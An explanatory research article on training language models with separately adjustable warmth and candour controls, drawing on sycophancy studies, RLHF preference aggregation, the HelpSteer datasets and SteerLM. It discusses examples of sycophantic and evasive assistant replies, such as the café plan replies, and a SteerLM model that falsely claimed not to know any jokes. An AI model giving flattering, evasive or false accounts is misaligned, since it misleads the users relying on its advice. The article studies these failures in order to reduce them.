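# Training language models with separately adjustable warmth and candour

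## What separate controls for warmth and candour would do

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models to answer users as assistants. Training largely determines how friendly an assistant's replies are, how long they run and how readily they contradict the user. Several research groups have built methods that let users adjust some of these qualities at inference time, when the finished model is in use. The user sets a number, called a control, and the replies change in one attribute, a quality that people or programs can score. Most published tests of these methods concern helpfulness, verbosity, humour or toxicity. Researchers have explored less whether the methods could also give a user one control for supportiveness and another for candour, and the answer depends partly on what those two words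 mean.

### Four replies to one business plan

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a board-game café, mentions having resigned from a salaried job the week before, and asks for an opinion. The café would need 200 paying customers a day to cover the rent. It has 24 seats and would open for ten hours a day, so if each visitor stays two and a half hours, it can serve 96 people a day.

| | Candid | Evasive |
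|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Handing in your notice must have been frightening, and I can see how much work went into this. I don't think the plan works as it stands, though. It needs 200 customers a day and the room can serve 96. Before you sign the lease, please ask your employer whether you could come back." | "Handing in your notice must have been frightening, and I can see how much work went into this. Every café has a few details to sort out in its first year. I'm here whenever you want to talk it through." |
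| **Cold** | "The plan fails. It needs 200 customers a day and the room can serve 96. Before you sign the lease, ask your employer whether you can come back." | "Café revenue depends on location, pricing and management. Consult an accountant before proceeding." |

Both candid replies contain the same facts and advice, and both warm replies open with the same sentence. With separate controls, the user could choose the row of this table with one and the column with the other.

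The warm replies open by acknowledging a feeling, without taking a view on whether resigning was wise. Endorsing the user's conduct would need a further sentence, such as "You were right to resign", which none of the four replies contains. People easily confuse sympathy with endorsement. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support from language models, points out that endorsement of a user's reading of events can come in the same warm, validating language as sympathy, so tone does little to distinguish them.

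Stating the unwelcome fact (200 customers, 96 places) is also different from softening the wording. "I don't think the plan works as it stands" is softer than "The plan fails", but the user learns the same thing from either. Too much softening, though, starts to remove content. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, a benchmark that scores sycophancy and the acknowledgement of feelings separately, give the example of a team lead who wants to send a complaint that accuses a colleague, without evidence, of missing a deadline on purpose. A reply that opens with praise for the draft and leaves the serious objection among minor edits, where the user may well miss it, fails their rule on clarity.

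### Why the definitions decide much of the answer

Supportiveness means how far a reply attends to the user's feelings and interests, and it does not require agreement. By that definition, the warm and evasive reply is only half supportive, because the user feels better but still signs the lease. The cold and candid reply neglects the user's feelings but serves their interests fairly well. So a control that actually increased supportiveness would probably also increase candour in a case like this one.

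However, researchers usually measure warmth, the friendly and caring manner in which people tend to express support. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. A reply can score highly on this measure without helping the user.

Candour also needs to be distinguished from bluntness. Candour is a matter of content, how fully a reply states relevant truths, including unwelcome ones, while bluntness is a matter of manner, how little a reply softens what it says. If "candour" meant bluntness, the two controls would work against each other almost by definition, because a blunter reply leaves out the reassurance and gentle phrasing that make a reply warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) combined directness with coldness in *Training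 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the same study. For the cold version, they asked another model to rewrite replies as concise, direct messages without care, empathy or reassurance. A "directness" control built on those rewrites would therefore be the warmth control reversed. They also told the model, for both warm and cold rewrites, to preserve all factual details, so candour was meant to stay the same. Whether it stays the same in a model trained on such rewrites is an empirical question, and the 2026 paper concludes that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default".

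Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or the user's conduct warrant. Adding "You were right to resign" to the warm and evasive reply would make it sycophantic. A reply can also be sycophantic without being warm, as in "The plan is sound. Proceed." *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar grid for a user who asks about a favourite poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. In that grid, the dismissive, sycophantic reply is "I like the poem."

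Some measures of sycophancy don't fully separate it from warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures what it calls social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, and counts emotional validation as one sign of it. The opening sentence of the warm and candid reply would probably count as sycophantic. Isley and colleagues tested how much this matters, using comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They took comments that blamed the person asking and had a model rewrite each one to show more willingness to engage with that person's view, which they call receptiveness. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored substantially higher for social sycophancy on a total that combined three of the *ELEPHANT* indicators with a measure of positivity. No training method could separate warmth from sycophancy on a measure like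 this, because warmth itself raises the score.

The experiment is direct evidence that manner can change while a judgment stays the same. It is weaker evidence about candour, since a rewrite can keep the judgment "you were in the wrong" but drop one of the reasons for it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does the reverse, comparing assistants that had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

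A developer who relies on readers' general impressions may find it hard to tell whether a control has changed sycophancy or empathy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to rate chatbots in written conversations, and ratings of the two went together. They also found three components of sycophancy, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Only uncritical agreement is plainly about content. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, treating validation as a matter of degree that becomes a problem when excessive. Judging whether it is excessive still requires the facts of the case, which tone doesn't supply.

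### How ordinary training fixes one balance

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change how a trained model writes. The developer collects prompts, each paired with the reply the model should have given, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make those replies more probable. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to make five models warmer. They started from 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 model replies, had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, and trained the models on the result. Measured warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. A model trained this way learns whatever mixture of warmth and candour its examples contain, and afterwards the user can only ask for a different mixture in the prompt.

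Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works from comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. People then look at pairs of replies and choose the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a number r that predicts those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

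A reply that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce high-reward replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

The reward r does not depend on who is asking. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the warm and candid reply about the café, and 30 prefer the cold and candid one. The best-fitting reward scores the warm reply higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and the last stage of training then pushes the assistant towards the warm reply for all 100 people. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, describe the result as alignment to an "average-user" preference. Chakraborty and colleagues found a more extreme effect on film-review data, where a majority of the preferences favoured positive sentiment and a minority favoured brevity.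 The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity completely. That experiment did not test warmth or candour, so extending its result to them is an inference, but the argument from the formula applies to any attribute on which raters differ.

"Average" is also slightly misleading. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward fitted to mixed preferences ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. The ranking doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters mildly prefer the warm and evasive reply and 40 strongly prefer the warm and candid one, the evasive reply ranks higher, even if the 40 stand to lose their savings. The same aggregation occurs when a developer pools choices from raters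 who use different criteria, such as kindness for one group and accuracy for another.

The alternative is to score the attributes separately, and then every outcome has two numbers. Say a model has four settings, which average the following scores out of 10:

| Setting | Warmth | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

B is better than D on both warmth and candour, so nobody who values both should choose D. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which improving one attribute means worsening the other. A developer can choose among them with a weighted sum of warmth and candour. Weights of 0.9 on warmth and 0.1 on candour select A, equal weights select B, and weights of 0.1 on warmth and 0.9 on candour select C.

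The front describes one model with its present training. If better data produced a setting that scored 9 on both, that setting would be the whole front, with no trade-off left. The idea also depends on more of each attribute being better, so a user who finds warmth from a machine irritating and wants a warmth score of 3 isn't asking for a point on this front.

### What "independent" could mean

Two controls might count as independent because the user can reach all four corners of the table of replies, or because moving one control leaves the other attribute unchanged, meaning there is no cross-effect. Controls can have either property without the other. In a shower with a hot tap and a cold tap, a person can get nearly any combination of temperature and flow, but turning either tap changes both. Warmth and candour controls could likewise let a user reach every corner by patiently adjusting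 one to compensate for the other. They could also have no cross-effect and still be of little use, if the candour control only ever moved candour from 5 to 6. Experiments can measure the size of a cross-effect.

Isley and colleagues measured deference by giving a model the same conflict twice, once in the words of the person asking and once as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means no net shift in blame between the two versions, and a higher score means that the model went easier on the person asking. Simply prompting for more receptiveness raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cross-effect of manner on judgment. The researchers then had each model write its answer first and revise the manner afterwards, while staying faithful to its original judgment. Receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and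 2.1 for Gemini, and the deference scores were 0.48 and 0.50. Both models could therefore reply receptively and still judge independently, and the cross-effect seems to depend a good deal on the procedure.

Pulipaka and colleagues found the reverse cross-effect, in which prompting for accuracy made models colder. They tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user kept up the pressure over five messages. When a system prompt told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The other seven models also became colder, some only slightly. A prompt written for both accuracy and warmth reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making it colder. The researchers tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so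 the improvement is likely to be smaller elsewhere.

Both studies provide direct evidence on whether a considerate manner can coexist with sound judgment, and on balance they suggest that it can. But they steer models with written instructions, and neither tests a numerical control that a user could set, so any conclusion about such controls is an inference.

A numerical control can work in one of three ways. The user can put a desired score in the prompt, as in SteerLM, which relies on a model fine-tuned on replies paired with their scores. The user can set how much each reward counts, as in Wang and colleagues' directional preference alignment. Or the user can choose the proportions for averaging the parameters of several specialised models, as in rewarded soups. All three first require a way to score warmth and candour separately.

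## The rating data: what HelpSteer measures and what it leaves out

SteerLM and directional preference alignment both learn from replies scored by people or programs, and researchers have trained both on HelpSteer, a series of datasets from NVIDIA. A control built on such scores can only change the qualities that the raters scored, so its effect depends largely on the instructions they received.

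### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used 10,459 prompts. Scale AI, an annotation company, wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters produced four replies to each prompt, and a rater scored each reply separately from 0 to 4 on five attributes. About 200 people in the United States rated the replies, after a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample replies. The team kept 37,120 rated replies.

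Many of the prompts asked for a summary, a rewrite or an extract from a supplied text, because models trained on earlier data had done badly at those tasks. The average prompt was nearly 2,500 characters long. Such tasks call for little sympathy and usually involve no unwelcome truth that a model could withhold. For instance, one example shown to raters asked for a passage about blue light to be cut to two sentences.

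*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second version, took over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. These prompts are closer to the café case. One conversation in the paper begins with a user who wants to calm a nervous new acquaintance, Dana, who is handing in her notice that day. The team collected two replies per prompt instead of four, from a wider range of models, and had at least three people rate each reply. If the three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the reply. About 1,000 people took part, and the team and its contractor threw out roughly half of the annotations. The final dataset contains 21,362 replies to 10,681 prompts.

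### Five attributes, none of them warmth or candour

HelpSteer2 kept the five attributes of the first version and most of their wording. The quotations below come from the original instructions.

| Attribute | What raters judged | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | "How useful and helpful the overall response is" | Misses what the user wanted | Fully meets the spirit of the request |
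| Correctness | "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes"; also whether the reply covers everything the prompt required | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | "self-consistent in terms of content, style of writing, and does not contradict itself" | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear |
| Complexity | Position on "a simple to complex spectrum" of language | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
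| Verbosity | Distance from "direct to the point without extra wordings" | As short as possible | Long, wordy or very detailed |

None of these definitions mentions the user's feelings, and the only requirement for style is that it stay consistent. Warmth could still affect the scores indirectly. A sentence of sympathy adds words the user didn't request, so it should raise the verbosity score and may lower the helpfulness score. In one worked example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a song contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same answer gets 3. A rater who applied that standard to the café replies would give the warm ones lower scores. Another rater might decide that a person who has just resigned wants some sympathy and give the warm replies higher scores, and the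 helpfulness score doesn't show which view the rater took.

The HelpSteer2 raters also gave each reply a pass or fail for safety. Bullying and harassment counted as fails, so this rating would catch cruel replies but not merely cold ones.

Open Assistant, an earlier dataset that NVIDIA's researchers combined with HelpSteer, comes closer to scoring manner. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) recruited over 13,000 volunteers to write and rate messages. Their scales included serious to humorous and rude to polite. Politeness is related to warmth, but "Consult an accountant before proceeding" is polite and still cold. The HelpSteer team used four Open Assistant labels, which they list as quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. Köpf and colleagues' list of human ratings includes rudeness but not toxicity, so the toxicity label may be the rudeness scale under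 another name.

The Open Assistant guidelines called for both warmth and candour. Volunteers who wrote replies were supposed to be friendly, not dodge questions, and not "hide facts to present a particular narrative". However, raters judged how well a reply followed the guidelines on a single quality scale, with accuracy and helpfulness first. A friendly but evasive reply and a curt but truthful one could both get middling scores. Because all the writers were supposed to be friendly, the dataset probably contains few replies that are both cold and candid.

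### Could correctness stand in for candour?

Correctness is the most plausible substitute, because it covers omissions as well as errors. The warm and evasive reply about the café contains no false statements, so a rater who checked only for those could give it a 4. A rater who calculated that the room can serve 96 people, when the rent requires 200, would see that the reply omits a necessary detail and might give it a 1 or a 2.

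Even with careful raters, the correctness score combines omissions with errors. Suppose another reply says frankly that the plan fails but miscalculates the capacity as 120. The guidelines give a 2 to replies that mix correct and incorrect information, and describe such replies as ones that may miss details or mislead. Both this reply and the evasive one could reasonably get a 2. A model trained on these scores couldn't learn whether a user who turns up "correctness" wants fewer omissions or better arithmetic.

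Completeness also depends on the request. If the user had given the same figures but only asked for a name for the café, a list of ten good names would deserve a 4, although a candid adviser would also mention the 96 places. The HelpSteer2 guidelines include checkboxes for replies that leave out key information and for replies that fail to address a mistake in the prompt. These are the closest the series comes to candour labels, but the correctness score alone doesn't show which box a rater ticked.

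An evasive reply should therefore get a lower correctness score when the user asked for the truth and the rater knew what it was. This is an inference from the instructions, since none of the HelpSteer papers tests correctness against a separate measure of candour.

### Scores that move together

Separate scores are useful for training separate controls only if the scores sometimes differ. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The last column gives the agreement between raters.

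| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 is 0.943. Squaring it shows that a straight-line relation with helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variance in correctness, leaving 11%, compared with 27% in the first HelpSteer. Correctness scores in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27 points, so the spread that remains once helpfulness is known is 1.27 × √0.11, or about 0.42 points. Someone who knew only a reply's helpfulness score could usually guess its correctness score to within half a point.

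A model can learn to adjust correctness separately from helpfulness only if its training data includes replies where the two differ. HelpSteer2 has very few replies that are accurate but useless, or useful but wrong, so a model asked for a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 0 would have almost no examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues warn, among the limitations of HelpSteer2, that some combinations of attributes are rarer than others and that a model may do worse on them. Verbosity is much easier to adjust separately because its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06. That leaves more than 99% of the variance unexplained, so the dataset contains short and long replies at every level of helpfulness.

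The HelpSteer2 team suggest that correctness became a better predictor because the newer models nearly always wrote coherently, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between replies. Taking several ratings and discarding outliers probably contributed as well, since random error weakens correlations. And some of the correlation is there by design. Helpfulness is an overall verdict on the reply, so it ought to follow correctness closely. (A rater's general impression may also spill over from one score to the next.)

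In the first HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so coherence, complexity and verbosity added almost nothing. The remaining 27% reflects rating errors and whatever else raters valued. That may include warmth, but this can't be checked because the dataset has no warmth score.

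This evidence bears directly on the five attributes but only indirectly on warmth and candour. A developer would need to know how strongly warmth and candour correlate with each other, which can't be calculated from the HelpSteer scores. In the Open Assistant data, humour has a correlation of only −0.10 with quality, which is a small hint that manner can vary fairly independently of quality. But a correlation near zero can also hide a curved relation. If people dislike both coldness and gushing, warmth could matter a great deal to them and still show almost no linear correlation with helpfulness.

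### What disagreement between raters does to a control

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. HelpSteer2 uses a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1.

Raters agreed poorly at first, at 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. The team clarified the instructions, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three ratings of each reply that agreed best, which raised agreement to 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.39 for coherence. They then dropped replies whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, which raised agreement to the 0.79 and 0.43 in the table. Because the team selected ratings partly for agreement, agreement between two new raters would probably be lower.

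Low agreement between raters weakens a control trained on their scores. Kappa can be read, roughly, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from the raters. On that reading, if one rater's coherence scores for two replies differ by 2 points, the replies really differ by about 0.9 points on average. If the scores are averages from three raters, the same 2-point gap reflects a real difference of about 1.4 points. Replies labelled "coherence 2" and "coherence 4" would still be more alike than their labels suggest, so a model trained on the averages would probably learn to change its writing by less than the user asked for.

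Raters' measured agreement on coherence was low partly because the scores varied so little. The average was 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly every reply gets a 3 or a 4, small differences of opinion account for most of the variation. A warmth score could easily have the same problem, since most assistants are friendly by default. The dataset would need some cold replies to make the warmth scale meaningful.

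Extra raters reduce random disagreement, but they don't correct a shared misunderstanding. Suppose most raters count "You were right to resign" as warmth. Their scores would agree closely, and a control trained on those scores would make the model more sycophantic whenever the user asked for more warmth.

### What newer datasets label

The third HelpSteer moved away from attribute scores. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed set of scores can't explain exactly what is wrong with a long reply. Raters instead wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on how helpful each reply was, and other people edited some of the replies to follow that feedback. For the companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters compared two replies to the same prompt and gave a score from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).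 They also scored the five familiar attributes, but the label released for each of the 40,476 comparisons is the single preference score. A developer who wants separate controls would find HelpSteer2 more useful, even though it is older and smaller.

The instructions for these comparisons also show how a single preference can work against warmth. Raters were told to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to slightly prefer the shorter reply if two were tied. The warm and candid reply about the café has 54 words and the cold and candid one has 28, but both give the same facts and advice. A rater who saw no other difference would have to choose the cold reply. The helpfulness score could reflect any quality that the other scores missed, so a rater who valued sympathy could have avoided the tie. However, the instructions never mention sympathy.

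HelpSteer3 raters would quite possibly have skipped the café prompt, because their guidelines excluded requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. One of the examples is a user who asks what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. The precaution is understandable, but it removes many of the conversations in which people most need both kindness and the truth.

The written feedback can still be turned into labels. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert it into 1,414 different yes-or-no principles, such as whether a reply is clear. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common. A reward model trained on these principles can score replies against whichever principle the user names, so in theory someone could score warmth and missing information separately. The team's benchmark for this ability covers seven principles, including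 whether key information is missing, but none concerns tone, so it doesn't test whether the model can judge warmth. They also mention another project, RewardAnything, in which four language models, rather than people, rated replies on 200 criteria covering both tone and content.

Research on mental health support comes closer to what separate controls would need. CounselBench contains 100 counselling questions with four replies to each. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that five people rated every reply for empathy, and *CARE-MH* (2026), which reruns the benchmark on newer models, lists a score for factual consistency. The same reply can therefore have separate scores for empathy and factual consistency. But 400 replies to single questions in one field are little data for training a general assistant, and a true but evasive reply would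 pass a test of factual consistency.

Other datasets in this field have similar gaps. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores empathy separately from professionalism, a criterion that penalises factual errors and advice without evidence. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), two experts with psychiatric training rated nine models' replies in 500 counselling conversations on six attributes, including empathy and informativeness. A reply can be informative without being candid. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which also rates empathy and informativeness, gives its top informativeness score to a reply with "relevant, rich detail", but such a reply can still leave out a fact that the user would rather not hear.

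### A dataset for warmth and candour

A suitable dataset would start with prompts that contain both a personal stake and an unwelcome truth that someone can check, like the café's 96 places. Each prompt would need four replies, one for every combination of warm or cold and candid or evasive. If the four score 0 or 4 on each attribute, the correlation between warmth and candour is exactly zero, because high warmth occurs as often with low candour as with high. The cold and evasive replies are needed even though nobody wants an assistant that answers that way, because without them the two scores would be correlated again. Replies with intermediate scores would also help, since users may want a 2 as well as a 0 or a 4.

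Sampling is unlikely to produce such a set. HelpSteer's four replies to each prompt all came from one model, and a model with a friendly manner will tend to be friendly in all four. Rewriting is more promising, because a model can usually change the manner of a text and keep its verdict, as Isley and colleagues found with comments on personal conflicts. Someone would still need to check the facts in each version, because editors don't always follow instructions. Some of the people who edited replies for *HelpSteer3* made the changes they personally thought were needed instead of following the feedback. Those edits shortened replies by 122 characters on average, while the good edits made them slightly longer.

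Separate groups of people should then rate content and tone. The content raters could agree on a list of the relevant truths before seeing any reply, then score candour by how many of them the reply states clearly enough for the user to notice. They would score accuracy separately, so that an honest mistake doesn't count as an evasion, and note any praise or agreement that the facts don't justify. The tone raters would score only warmth, and would be told not to count endorsement as warmth.

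The warm café replies average 47 words and the cold ones about 20, so a model trained on replies like these might respond to the warmth control mainly by writing more. The writers could match the lengths, or the developer could add verbosity as another score so that the model learns warmth and length separately.

A dataset the size of HelpSteer2 with four replies per prompt would need about 5,300 prompts. If three raters scored every reply for warmth, candour, accuracy and unjustified agreement, they would produce about 256,000 scores, compared with about 320,000 collected for HelpSteer2. A company like NVIDIA could therefore afford the rating, and most of the additional cost would come from writing the replies and the lists of facts.

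## Fine-tuning on attribute scores: SteerLM

SteerLM puts attribute scores before each reply in the training examples, so that a user can later ask for a score by writing it in the same place. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed this form of attribute-conditioned fine-tuning at NVIDIA as a simpler alternative to RLHF that let users control some settings. The method needs no reinforcement learning, so it takes fairly little compute. For the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues used 1,536 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on a SteerLM model with 70 billion parameters, and 7,168 on an RLHF model for comparison.

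### The four steps

**Step 1: train a model to predict scores.** Dong and colleagues chose seven of the attributes in the Open Assistant ratings, converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9, and wrote the numbers as a line of text:

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

They then fine-tuned a language model to write this line after reading a prompt and a reply. If x is the prompt, y the reply and v the line of scores, training minimises the loss

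L₁ = −E Σₜ log P(vₜ | x, y, v₁ … vₜ₋₁)

where vₜ is the t-th fragment of the line and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the scores that people actually gave. The model writes the scores from left to right, so it has already written the quality score when it gets to humour, and the first score can influence the second. In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues used a regression model instead, with a separate numerical output for each attribute, and found that it worked better. That would probably be the safer choice for warmth and candour too, since a predictor that had just written "warmth:4" might rely on it when scoring candour.

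**The second step is to label other datasets.** The predictor assigns unscored replies the most probable score for each attribute. Dong and colleagues used it on 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset without attribute scores. They also replaced the volunteers' scores in Open Assistant with predicted ones, partly to even out differences between strict and lenient raters. To test the change, they had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions. The model's total rose from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's.

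With this step, a developer could pay people to rate about 20,000 replies for warmth and candour, then label several hundred thousand more by machine. Warmth should be fairly easy to predict, since it shows in the wording. Candour is harder, because the predictor, like a human rater, would have to work out the café's capacity before it could give the warm but evasive reply a low score.

**Step 3: fine-tune on replies and their scores.** A second model learns to write the reply, given the prompt and the scores:

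L₂ = −E Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with v added to the model's input. The line of scores comes just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. Each reply in a conversation has its own line of scores, so a user could change the settings partway through.

NVIDIA's models have no warmth or candour score, but the training examples for such a model might look like this:

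| Line of scores | Start of the reply that follows it |
|---|---|
| `warmth:4,candour:4` | "Handing in your notice must have been frightening, and I can see how much work went into this. I don't think the plan works as it stands, though…" |
| `warmth:4,candour:0` | "Handing in your notice must have been frightening, and I can see how much work went into this. Every café has a few details to sort out…" |
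| `warmth:0,candour:4` | "The plan fails. It needs 200 customers a day and the room can serve 96…" |
| `warmth:0,candour:0` | "Café revenue depends on location, pricing and management…" |

The user would move two sliders, and the software would write the matching line into the prompt. A practical version would also include the accuracy and verbosity scores proposed earlier, as in `warmth:4,candour:4,accuracy:4,verbosity:2`.

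**Step 4: retrain on the model's own replies.** Dong and colleagues listed every combination of scores in the training data, kept those with a quality of 9, and asked the model from step 3 for replies with scores drawn from that list. The predictor from step 1 scored the new replies, and the model trained on them with the same loss as before, with each reply labelled with the predicted scores rather than the requested ones. If the model was asked for a humour score of 9 but wrote a reply that scored 5, the reply became an example of humour 5. This step raised the GPT-4 grade only from 103.7% to 104.2% of ChatGPT's, and the HelpSteer team left it out because it improved their results so little.

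This training teaches the model which replies go with which scores in the data. It doesn't check that a user who asks for a score gets a reply that matches it. If the prompt alone makes the reply fairly predictable, the model can reach a low loss while making little use of the scores, so only a test can show how much a requested score affects the reply.

### What happened when researchers moved the controls

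The two NVIDIA papers measured three controls:

| Control | Measure | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Average score from a toxicity classifier, 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Verbosity | Average length in characters | 422 | 1,125 |
| Complexity | US school grade needed to read the reply | 8.5 | 9.1 |

To test toxicity, Dong and colleagues used the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, chosen from those with the most inappropriate replies. They scored the answers with Google's Perspective API classifier. The average score rose with the toxicity setting, from 0.063 at 0 to 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. Even at the maximum setting, the average stayed near the bottom of the scale, and more than half of the rise came between 0 and 3. Doubling the setting from 3 to 6 did not double the score.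 The averages also don't show whether all the replies became slightly more toxic or a few became very toxic.

The verbosity setting had a much stronger effect than the complexity setting. Replies at the longest setting were about 2.7 times as long as those at the shortest, while changing the complexity setting moved the reading grade by only 0.6 of a school year. In the main results of the HelpSteer paper, a model with complexity at its maximum of 4 had a reading grade of 8.7, closer to the bottom of that range than to the top. The reading grade therefore seems to depend on something besides the complexity setting, perhaps the other scores or the choice of prompts.

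These results are direct evidence about toxicity, length and reading level, but only suggestive evidence about warmth. Averaging them into one verdict on "SteerLM control" would be misleading because the results for the first three differ so much. Warmth may resemble verbosity, since a model can add a kind sentence to almost any reply. However, a candour setting can't make a model report a problem it hasn't detected.

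Neither paper reports how adjusting one of these controls affects the other attributes, but the sample replies give some hints. Asked "What is gravity?" at low complexity, the HelpSteer model described a force that keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. At high complexity, it added that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime. In this example, asking for simpler language also removed some of the physics.

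The humour test gives a clearer example, although it used only two prompts. When asked for a joke with humour set to 9, Dong and colleagues' model told one. At 6 or lower it answered "I don't know any jokes", which was false, so a style control had changed what the model said about itself. The model had most likely learned which replies go with low humour scores, and a reply to a request for a joke scores low mainly when it contains no joke. A candour control could fail in a similar way. Replies that score 0 for candour leave out what the user needs to know, and a model could easily do this by answering "I can't tell whether the plan will work", which would give the user a false claim of ignorance as well as an omission.

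The other prompt was "What's a good way to spend a day?" With humour set low, the model gave a long list of activities, and at 6 it added a reminder to brush your teeth. At 9 it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" Many people would read that as affection, so turning up humour seems to have also raised something close to warmth.

### Does each label govern its own quality?

Wang and colleagues also tested the HelpSteer labels by retraining the model without one of the five scores and measuring its replies with one metric for each attribute. They conclude that removing a label makes the model worse on the metric for that label, and suggest that SteerLM can use each attribute effectively. If that were right, it would be encouraging for anyone hoping to add warmth and candour as attributes.

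The next table shows each metric's change from the full model. MT Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers in a list of options. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a rise means less coherent writing.

| Label removed | Helpfulness (MT Bench) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Incoherence (perplexity) | Complexity (school grade) | Verbosity (characters) |
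|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.37 | +0.014 | +0.19 | −0.09 | −107 |
| Correctness | −0.62 | −0.014 | +0.14 | +0.33 | −17 |
| Coherence | −0.41 | −0.023 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −23 |
| Complexity | −0.42 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.64 | −50 |
| Verbosity | −0.47 | −0.040 | +0.84 | −0.33 | −171 |

The claim is literally true, because removing each label worsened its own metric. But for three of the five attributes, removing a different label worsened the metric more. TruthfulQA fell by 0.014 without the correctness label, by 0.023 without coherence, by 0.024 without complexity and by 0.040 without verbosity. Removing the helpfulness label lowered MT Bench less than removing any other label did. Coherence worsened most without the verbosity label. Only the complexity and verbosity metrics changed most when their own labels were removed, as the claim suggests.

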